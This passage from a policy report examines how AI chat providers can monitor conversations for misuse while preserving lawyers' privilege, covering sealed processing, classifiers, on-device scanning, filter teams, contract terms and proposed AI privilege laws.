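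Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on its own AI chips in a sealed environment. WhatsApp's version, Private Processing, lets users request AI features such as summaries of their encrypted messages. Meta promises in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) to make these features optional and to let users stop others in a chat from using the chat's messages with AI. The second promise would matter to a lawyer whose client uses AI to summarise long conversations.

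In 2026 Meta extended the technology from summaries to a full chatbot. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announces Incognito Chat, which does not save conversations. Meta says nobody but the user can read them, and contrasts this with other companies' incognito modes, in which the provider can still see the questions and answers. If Incognito Chat works as Meta says, its free users could have stronger technical protection than paying customers of a service that allows human review.

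OpenAI has announced plans for a similar design that would give staff more access. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) describes encryption that would keep messages inaccessible even to OpenAI, alongside fully automated safety checks. OpenAI could still escalate serious risks, including threats to life, to a small team of human reviewers. Privacy Guides found it unclear whether OpenAI's servers would ever process readable text, or whether the company meant to encrypt only the saved history.

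### What can go wrong with the seal

Attestation shows which software is running, but not that the software is safe. A programming mistake could cause the software to write the prompt to an ordinary log, and the fingerprint would still match. Researchers can find such mistakes only if the company publishes enough of the software and they have time to study it. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) noted that questions about verification remained three months after the launch.

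The hardware can fail too. Researchers have repeatedly recovered secrets from sealed areas by measuring how long operations take or which parts of memory the processor uses. In 2025, several academic teams attached inexpensive equipment to the memory of servers with Intel or AMD chips and broke some of the chips' protections. An attacker who steals the key a chip uses for attestation can pass off an unsealed computer as a sealed one.

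Attacks on the memory require physical access to the server, so they are difficult for a stranger but not for the provider, which owns or rents the machines. Sealed processing therefore protects better against a curious employee or a routine demand for stored chats than against a company determined to break its own system. Protection against employees and routine demands is probably more important for privilege, since courts ask whether a client took reasonable steps and do not expect perfect secrecy.

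The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that users of these services must still trust the chip manufacturer, outside network companies, and whatever system the provider uses to monitor for abuse.

### A classifier inside the seal

A classifier is a program, so it can run in the sealed area beside the model. The provider must decide what the classifier may report. If it can only make the model refuse, only the answer to the user leaves the sealed area. This design has the same weaknesses as other checks without storage, but outsiders can verify that the software has no other way to send data out.

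A classifier could also send the provider an alert. With 20 categories and five severity levels, an alert has 100 possible values and carries at most 7 bits of information, while a page of text contains thousands. But even one bit, a yes or no, can reveal a secret if the question is specific enough. For example, a classifier that reported whether a lawyer was preparing a guilty plea would disclose the most important fact in the case.

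Users would therefore want to know what the classifier looks for, but providers have a reason to hide that from people who want to evade it. As a compromise, providers could publish the code that restricts alerts to a category and a severity, and let an independent auditor inspect the classifier in confidence. Users could then verify how much information the alerts reveal, but would have to trust the auditor about what the alerts mean.

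To suspend anyone, the provider also needs to know whose account triggered an alert. Apple and Meta designed their systems to hide from the server which user sent a request. Their classifiers could refuse a dangerous request, but the companies would have trouble stopping the same person from trying again. A service that attaches an account name to each alert gives up part of this protection. A lawyer may prefer such alerts to human review, though one linking a named defence lawyer to poisons could still attract police attention.

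The system could look for patterns that develop over time if it stored encrypted conversations that only the sealed software could open. This would catch some of what live checks miss, but attackers could target the stored privileged text and courts could demand it.

Meta did not explain in its launch announcement how it would detect misuse in Incognito Chat. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company cannot see what people ask it. The same question applies to the model's mistakes. If the model gives a user dangerous advice, Meta may not find out unless the user complains and supplies the conversation.

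### Checks on the user's device

Software could instead run a classifier on the user's phone or computer to check each prompt before sending it. The classifier can warn the user, block the request or send an alert. This helps professionals because the provider never receives a blocked prompt, and a lawyer who gets a warning can rewrite the question before anyone else sees it.

The best-known proposal came from Apple, which announced in August 2021 that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Staff would have been able to see matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

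Hal Abelson and 13 other computer security experts objected to this kind of scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). Once every phone contains a scanner, they argued, only policy stops a government from demanding that it search for other things, and users cannot easily tell what it searches for. The scanner also runs on a device that holds files its owner never meant to share. Criminals can study their own copy to learn how to evade it, or create harmless-looking files that trigger it to incriminate someone else.

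Part of this objection is weaker for cloud chatbots, because the user is about to send the prompt to a company anyway, and checking only that prompt on the device reveals nothing new. The objection applies in full to a model that runs on the lawyer's own computer, because an outsider would learn about the conversation only through a local scanner that sent alerts. The point about evasion applies in both cases, since a person planning harm could alter the local software.

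Professionals can protect themselves with local software, without any alerts. Mireshghallah and Li recommend reducing data on the user's side and using hybrid systems. For example, a small local model could handle the client's story while a stronger remote model answers general questions. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that masks personal details in text. Anyone can download it, so a law firm could run it on its own machines before sending a document to a chatbot.

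Masking is imperfect. In Annamalai and colleagues' Clio experiment, the smaller Claude model was told to remove identifying details but left the user's gender in 53 percent of its summaries and the disease in 49 percent. Privacy Filter is a different, more specialised tool, but masking names does not help if the facts identify the case.

### What end-to-end encryption requires

End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message, even though a company carries it. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) concludes that messaging services can add AI features without breaking this guarantee, but only in some arrangements.

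They recommend that companies not use encrypted messages to train models shared between users. Companies should process messages on the user's own device where possible. If processing happens elsewhere, it must be impossible for any third party to see or use the content, and the system may use it only to fulfil that user's requests. Companies should not describe a service as end-to-end encrypted without qualification if a third party uses message content by default. AI features should generally stay off until users turn them on.

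A safety alert does not meet this standard, even if it contains no words from the conversation. Knodel and colleagues explain that end-to-end encryption protects everything that can be worked out from a message, even its first letter. An alert that labels a conversation "poisons" reveals far more than a first letter. It also serves the provider's purposes rather than fulfilling the user's request. A classifier that can only refuse comes closer to the standard, although it is hard to see how refusing a request fulfils it.

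A conversation can be privileged even if the company carrying it knows something about it. A telephone company, for example, knows that a client called a criminal lawyer and for how long. A design that gives the provider only an alert might therefore break the promise of end-to-end encryption but still keep the conversation confidential enough for a court. Providers that use such a design should avoid claiming that nobody can learn anything about a conversation, because this could mislead clients about what they are risking.

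Knodel and colleagues also point out that encryption protects people better when its use is unremarkable. If only defence lawyers and people with something to hide used a sealed chatbot, having an account would itself be revealing. Lawyers would benefit if providers offered sealed processing to everyone, but providers could then see far fewer conversations.

### The designs compared

The table shows how each system would work if it performed as its designers intend. The entries for sealed processing with alerts and for checks on the device describe possible designs, because no major AI provider has published full details of either for a general chatbot.

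| Design | Text exposed to the provider's staff | Misuse detected | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live classifier, no storage | None | Dangerous single requests, but not slow patterns | What it blocks, but not whether it deletes the text |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | None unless the customer shares it | Single requests and patterns across related ones | Who holds the text and keys; the rest depends on documentation from OpenAI |
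| Clio, for research | Summaries of groups | Broad trends, but not individual users | Published method and outside privacy tests |
| Clio, for safety | Summaries linked to accounts, then flagged conversations | Coordinated accounts and new kinds of misuse, but not rare single cases | Published method, but not how staff use their access |
| Differentially private summaries | Keywords with added noise | Broad trends only | The mathematical guarantee, if the company publishes ε and the code |
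| Sealed processing, refusals only | None | Dangerous single requests, but not repeat offenders | The software's fingerprint, and its behaviour if the company publishes the code |
| Sealed processing with alerts | None, but staff see a category and perhaps an account | Single requests, and patterns if the seal keeps encrypted text | How much can leave, but perhaps not what the classifier looks for |
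| Checks on the user's device | None, unless alerts include text | Careless misuse, but not people who alter the software | The local software, which attackers can study too |

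## Contracts, review procedures and laws that could protect privileged conversations

Even with sealed processing, a person must read the conversation to understand some alerts. The provider and the law firm can agree by contract who will read it, what duty of secrecy the reader owes, and what happens to the text afterwards. But a contract cannot guarantee that a court will treat the conversation as privileged, so some lawyers and legislators also want to change the law.

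### Review by the customer

OpenAI's and Anthropic's new safeguards let customers investigate flags themselves. At a law firm, the alert could go to a lawyer outside the case team, such as the partner responsible for professional ethics. The partner would find the flagged conversation in the firm's own records, see that the questions about toxins were part of work on a murder defence, and tell the provider only that the use was legitimate. The partner already owes the client confidentiality, so the review would not expose the conversation to an outsider. But the upload itself would still waive privilege on the broadest reading of Rakoff's footnote.

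If the partner instead finds a plan to kill someone, Rule 1.6 permits the partner to warn the police. The lawyers' standard for breaking confidentiality would then apply, rather than the provider's looser one.

This arrangement fails if the reviewer is involved in the misuse. A sole practitioner would receive alerts about their own conversations, and a larger firm may have a dishonest lawyer. In June 2019 federal agents searched a Baltimore law firm because they suspected one of its partners of obstructing an investigation and the partner's client, also a lawyer, of helping drug dealers launder money. According to the Fourth Circuit in *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (2019), the government argued that giving the firm search terms would have revealed what the agents were looking for and might have helped the partner obstruct them.

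An alert sent to a dishonest firm carries the same risk, because it shows the user what the classifier detected. A provider could require sole practitioners to name an outside lawyer as their reviewer. It could also suspend an account after repeated severe alerts, even if the customer calls every one harmless.

### Reviewers who promise secrecy

A provider could keep its own reviewers but have them promise secrecy to the law firm, as German law requires of lawyers' service providers. The firm might then argue that the reviewers are the lawyer's helpers under *Kovel* and that their review therefore does not affect privilege.

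Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) lists three conditions for that protection: the lawyer employs the helper, the communication is confidential, and the helper's role is to make a complex subject understandable to the lawyer. A promise of secrecy helps only with the second condition. The other two remain unmet because the provider employs the reviewer, who reads the note to find out whether the user is dangerous.

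Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, read the rule about employment more generously. They note that courts have also protected helpers chosen by the client, including a son-in-law who interpreted while a client discussed his Farsi notes with his lawyer. They think the test is whether involving the helper was necessary for the lawyer's services. A provider could argue that review is necessary because it would not offer the model without review. But the First Circuit has held that convenience is not enough, and OpenAI offers a service without human review, which undermines the argument here too.

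The promise of secrecy is more useful as evidence that the client meant the conversation to stay confidential. Roth and Wexler argue that the legal test is whether a client took reasonable steps to keep a secret, not whether the steps worked. For example, someone who confides in an impostor keeps the privilege if they reasonably believed the impostor was a lawyer. Lawfare describes a similar test for privileged files in cloud storage, in which the vendor's precautions matter.

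A promise of confidentiality would offer little protection if the reviewer could pass the text to colleagues who decide on police referrals, so the contract would have to forbid the reviewer to report anything except a threat to life. Under that limit, a reviewer who discovered a planned investment fraud could close the account but not warn the investors. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that a contractual promise of confidentiality may not create a privilege, so a court might still order the reviewer to testify.

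### Filter teams

Prosecutors have a similar problem when agents seize a lawyer's files, so a separate filter team reads the files first. Until recently, courts did little to supervise these teams, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2022).

The filter team in the Baltimore search included prosecutors from another branch of the same US Attorney's Office, tax and drug agents, and a paralegal. Agents copied the partner's entire mailbox of about 52,000 e-mails. The firm found that only 116 came from the suspected client, went to him or contained his surname. Many others concerned different clients, some of whom the same office was investigating or prosecuting. The team could send any document it considered unprivileged to the prosecutors on the case without asking the firm or a judge. It could also contact the firm's clients and ask them to waive privilege.

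The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, stopped the team's review. It found three main errors in the magistrate judge's approval:

- Deciding what is privileged is a court's job, and the magistrate judge had given it to the executive branch, including agents who were not lawyers.
- She had approved the team before the search, without hearing from the firm or knowing what the agents would seize.
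- She had given no sign of weighing the principles that protect lawyers' relationships with their clients.

The judges also worried that filter teams make mistakes. In the prosecution of the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega, a filter team had given investigators tapes of conversations between lawyer and client. Another team, in Maryland, had disclosed thousands of potentially privileged documents. The judges wrote, borrowing a phrase from the Sixth Circuit, that using a filter team left "the government's fox" guarding the law firm's henhouse. They had the magistrate judge review the files instead.

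Courts have not banned filter teams altogether. Roth and Wexler cite a 2021 decision in which the Eleventh Circuit upheld a filter procedure. But judges have applied the Fourth Circuit's concern to other confidential material. In January 2026 the FBI seized six devices from Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter. Judge William Porter ruled that the court would search them instead of the Justice Department, and a district judge upheld his decision in May, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*In the matter of the search of the real property and premises*, 2026).

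An AI provider could have its own filter team read law firms' flagged conversations and give enforcement staff only a verdict. The rule about delegating a court's work would not apply to a private company, but the concern about conflicts of interest would. After Tumbler Ridge, a provider has reason to treat a doubtful conversation as a threat, and both teams would answer to the same managers. A retired judge or an outside lawyer whom the provider and the firm choose together would be more neutral.

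Neutral review can be slow. Agents searched the Baltimore firm on June 18, and the appeals court did not transfer the review to the magistrate judge until September 12. When someone threatens to kill a person tonight, a reviewer must be on duty and able to act within the hour.

A contract also cannot keep the police from obtaining a conversation with a warrant. In *United States v. Kim*, which Roth and Wexler discuss, the court in June 2026 rejected a defendant's privilege challenge to a warrant for his ChatGPT prompts. Privilege can still limit what investigators read afterwards. If the provider marked the poisoning note as coming from a law firm, the police would at least know that they might need a neutral reviewer.

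### Verified professional accounts

A provider could verify that a user is a lawyer by confirming the person's identity, checking their licence against the bar's register, and repeating the check periodically. It could then use the account's professional status to raise the classifier score needed to flag a conversation, choose who reviews a flag, or mark stored text as possibly privileged.

Raising the score is the riskiest use of verified status, because the more protection the status gives, the less reliably it indicates good intentions. In an invented example, people planning harm ask 100 of every 100,000 questions about lethal doses from the general public, compared with 10 of every 100,000 from verified lawyers. Treating the lawyers more leniently seems reasonable at those rates, but if that leniency attracts people who ask 50 more dangerous questions through stolen or borrowed accounts,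 the lawyers' rate rises about sixfold.

A licence shows that someone may practise law, but it does not show that a particular question is for a client. The suspected client in the Baltimore case was himself a lawyer. A dangerous user could also buy a lawyer's password, or a client could use the lawyer's account. Verifying that a user is a lawyer is therefore safest if it changes only who reviews flagged conversations and leaves the classifier and the model's refusals the same.

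A licence check would also leave out people who represent themselves, such as Warner, Morgan and Recchio. A provider could accept a court case number instead, but this would be easier to abuse, because a person can start a lawsuit without a professional licence.

The table assumes that a classifier flags the poisoning note under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who reads the note | What an innocent client gains | What a dangerous user could exploit |
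|---|---|---|---|
| Review by the customer | A lawyer outside the defence team | No outsider reads the client's account | A complicit reviewer can clear the flag and warn the user |
| Provider's reviewers who promise secrecy | A provider employee | The employee may not report a past killing | The employee may not report crimes that threaten nobody's life |
| Provider's filter team | A separate group of employees | Enforcement staff see only a verdict | The team may believe a false story about legal work |
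| Neutral outside reviewer | A retired judge or independent lawyer | The reader has no stake in reporting the user | Harm may occur before the review |
| Verified account | Whichever reviewer the provider assigns to professionals | The police learn that the text may be privileged | Someone can steal, buy or share the account |

### Terms for a contract

The Illinois ARDC's *GAI Terms of Use Checklist* allows a provider to use client data to prevent abuse, and the clause in *Morgan* does not mention the provider's own staff. A firm that wants to control human review needs more specific terms. The draft below is for a business service in which the customer reviews flags first:

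1. Purpose: The provider may use the customer's content only to answer requests, to run automated checks for the kinds of misuse listed in this contract, and to comply with the law. It may not train any model or classifier on the content.
2. Access: The provider's staff may read content only if an automated check finds a risk of death or serious injury and the customer's reviewer does not answer the alert within one hour. Each reader must promise the customer secrecy in writing and read only what is necessary to assess the risk. The provider must record each access in a log that the customer can inspect.
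3. Storage: The provider deletes content after answering, except that it may keep flagged content for up to 30 days, encrypted and separate from other customers' data.
4. Notice: Before disclosing content to an outsider, the provider notifies the customer and waits ten working days, or as long as a court order allows. If the law forbids notice, the provider gives it as soon as the law permits. If a life is in immediate danger, the provider may disclose the necessary facts at once. It must mark them as possibly privileged and notify the customer within 24 hours.
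5. Deletion: The provider deletes flagged content when it closes the flag or after 30 days, whichever comes first, and confirms this in writing. If the law requires longer storage, the provider tells the customer why, where the law allows. A company that buys the provider's business takes on the same duties.
6. Privilege: The provider holds the content for the customer and has no authority to waive a client's privilege or work-product protection.

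If the firm's reviewer answers the alert about the poisoning note within an hour, nobody at the provider is allowed to read the note. The provider sends notice of a disclosure to the firm because it may not know who the client is. The firm can then tell the client and ask a court to block the disclosure. The privilege term would not bind a court, but it would counter a prosecutor's argument that the provider's terms authorised the provider to give up the client's privilege.

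A dangerous user could act or destroy evidence during the hour. For threats of mass harm, the provider might reasonably insist on reading the text immediately. It would still have to report apparent child abuse material, whatever the contract says.

A large law firm may be able to negotiate such terms, but a sole practitioner usually has to accept the provider's standard ones. A bar association could negotiate a contract for all its members. However, no contract between a firm and a provider can control what the police do with a report. Only courts and legislatures can impose the separate control on punishment that Cheon and colleagues recommend.

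### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an "AI privilege" in June 2025, a few weeks after a court ordered the company to preserve deleted chats. In September, he wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that conversations with AI need the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. He proposed exceptions under which software would still look for serious misuse and people might review the most critical risks, such as plans to harm others. Under this proposal, a user could keep a conversation out of court even if OpenAI's staff had read it. The privilege would also benefit OpenAI, since litigants have obtained millions of its users' chats.

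In February 2026, the Arizona House of Representatives passed *House Bill 2410* (2026), which would have made a communication with an AI privileged if the person would have had a privilege "had the person sought the advice from a human professional". Its sponsor, the lawyer Alexander Kolodin, argued that people need to speak frankly to get good medical or legal advice. He wanted the courts to work out the details, according to Sievers's *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (2026). A Senate committee held the bill in March, and it died in June (BillTrack50, 2026).

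The bill's single sentence did not address providers' access to conversations. A prosecutor could have argued that this access defeated privilege, just as a safety reviewer's presence would during a consultation with a human lawyer. The bill also would not have helped Heppner, because federal courts apply federal privilege law in federal criminal cases.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins opposes any privilege for conversations with AI. He looks for the human relationship that Rakoff stressed, a listener with an enforceable duty of secrecy, a protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence, and he finds none of these in such conversations. He also warns that people could put ordinary documents through a chatbot to hide them from opponents, and that providers could use the privilege to keep records from regulators.

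The warning about hiding documents is a strong objection to a broad privilege. Someone planning a poisoning could present every question about toxins as a request for legal advice. The crime-fraud exception might defeat the claim of privilege, but only after a court had examined it. The objection that providers owe no duty of secrecy is weaker, since a legislature could impose one. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that a credible privilege might require providers to be legally or technically unable to read protected conversations. A privilege with Altman's exceptions for human review would not meet that standard.

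Robbins instead proposes that legislatures limit how long providers keep sensitive conversations, require independent audits, and allow emergency disclosure only under a judge's supervision. That supervision could help the client in the poisoning case more than a privilege would, because a judge might stop a mistaken report before the police read it. It would also delay reports of real threats.

Other proposals are narrower. In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, Swire says a privilege is worth exploring where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a lawyer or doctor. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) would treat the chats of people without lawyers, including the AI's answers, as opinion work product. That would give Morgan the stronger protection that Dominguez Braswell reserved for lawyers and other representatives. The general idea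 is older than chatbots. Ward cites a 2007 article by Matthew Werner on a qualified privilege for search queries.

Roth and Wexler would start with existing law. A client's exchange with a chatbot could be privileged if it was necessary for getting legal services from a lawyer, for example because an overworked public defender had no time to do the analysis. The client would have to prove that it was necessary, perhaps with a statement from the lawyer. Roth and Wexler note that federal judges already have the power to recognise a new privilege if existing law is inadequate.

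The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Representative Foushee introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would protect chats without making them privileged. The government could compel a provider to produce chats only with a warrant under the federal wiretap statute. Providers would have to delete chats when users asked, and could not normally keep them for more than five years. On disclosure, the bill limits only what the government may compel and does not restrict voluntary reports. It is therefore narrower than the privacy group EPIC suggests when it describes the bill as preventing companies from giving chats to the police without a warrant.

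The bill also forbids providers from claiming that a user's chats are confidential. This would stop companies from misleading consumers, but the ban has no exception for business customers whose contracts promise confidentiality. Read literally, it could prohibit the confidentiality terms that a law firm needs, and prosecutors could cite it as evidence that no user should expect confidentiality. A careful amendment would let providers promise the confidentiality they can legally and technically maintain.

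### A rule that safety review is not waiver

A legislature could prevent monitoring from waiving privilege without changing which communications are privileged. The law might provide that sending a privileged communication to an AI service, or allowing the provider to check it for misuse, does not by itself waive privilege or work-product protection if the holder took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. New York and California already have comparable rules that preserve privilege when people who deliver e-mail need access to it.

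The New York City Bar Association task force supports distinguishing a provider's internal processing and storage from disclosure to an adversary, or to an unrelated outsider who makes it materially more likely that an adversary will get the information. But it concedes that courts more readily find that disclosure waives attorney-client privilege than work-product protection, which is a reason to put the distinction in a statute.

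Existing law gives some protection to clients whose lawyers upload their secrets. Roth and Wexler note that the privilege belongs to the client, so it generally survives a lawyer's unauthorised disclosure. They cite a 2018 case in which the Seventh Circuit found no waiver after a lawyer sent an e-mail by mistake. The defence lawyer uploaded the poisoning note on purpose, so a prosecutor could argue that this case is different. The proposed rule would bar the argument that safety monitoring alone had ended the privilege.

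The rule would not protect conversations that were never privileged. Roth and Wexler give the example of a client who confesses a robbery to a lawyer and later writes the same confession in a diary. The confession to the lawyer stays privileged, but the police can use the diary. The rule would not protect Heppner's chats either, because he wrote them for Claude and not for his lawyers.

For the same reason, the rule would give a dangerous user little to exploit. Putting a business memo through a chatbot would not make it privileged, the crime-fraud exception would still apply, and the provider could still warn the police about a planned killing. A corrupt lawyer's files would stay protected until prosecutors showed that the exception applied, as paper files already do.

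The innocent client could keep the poisoning note out of the trial but not stop the police from reading it after a mistaken report. To prevent that, the law would also have to require the police to send a referred legal file to a judge or another neutral reviewer before investigators read it.
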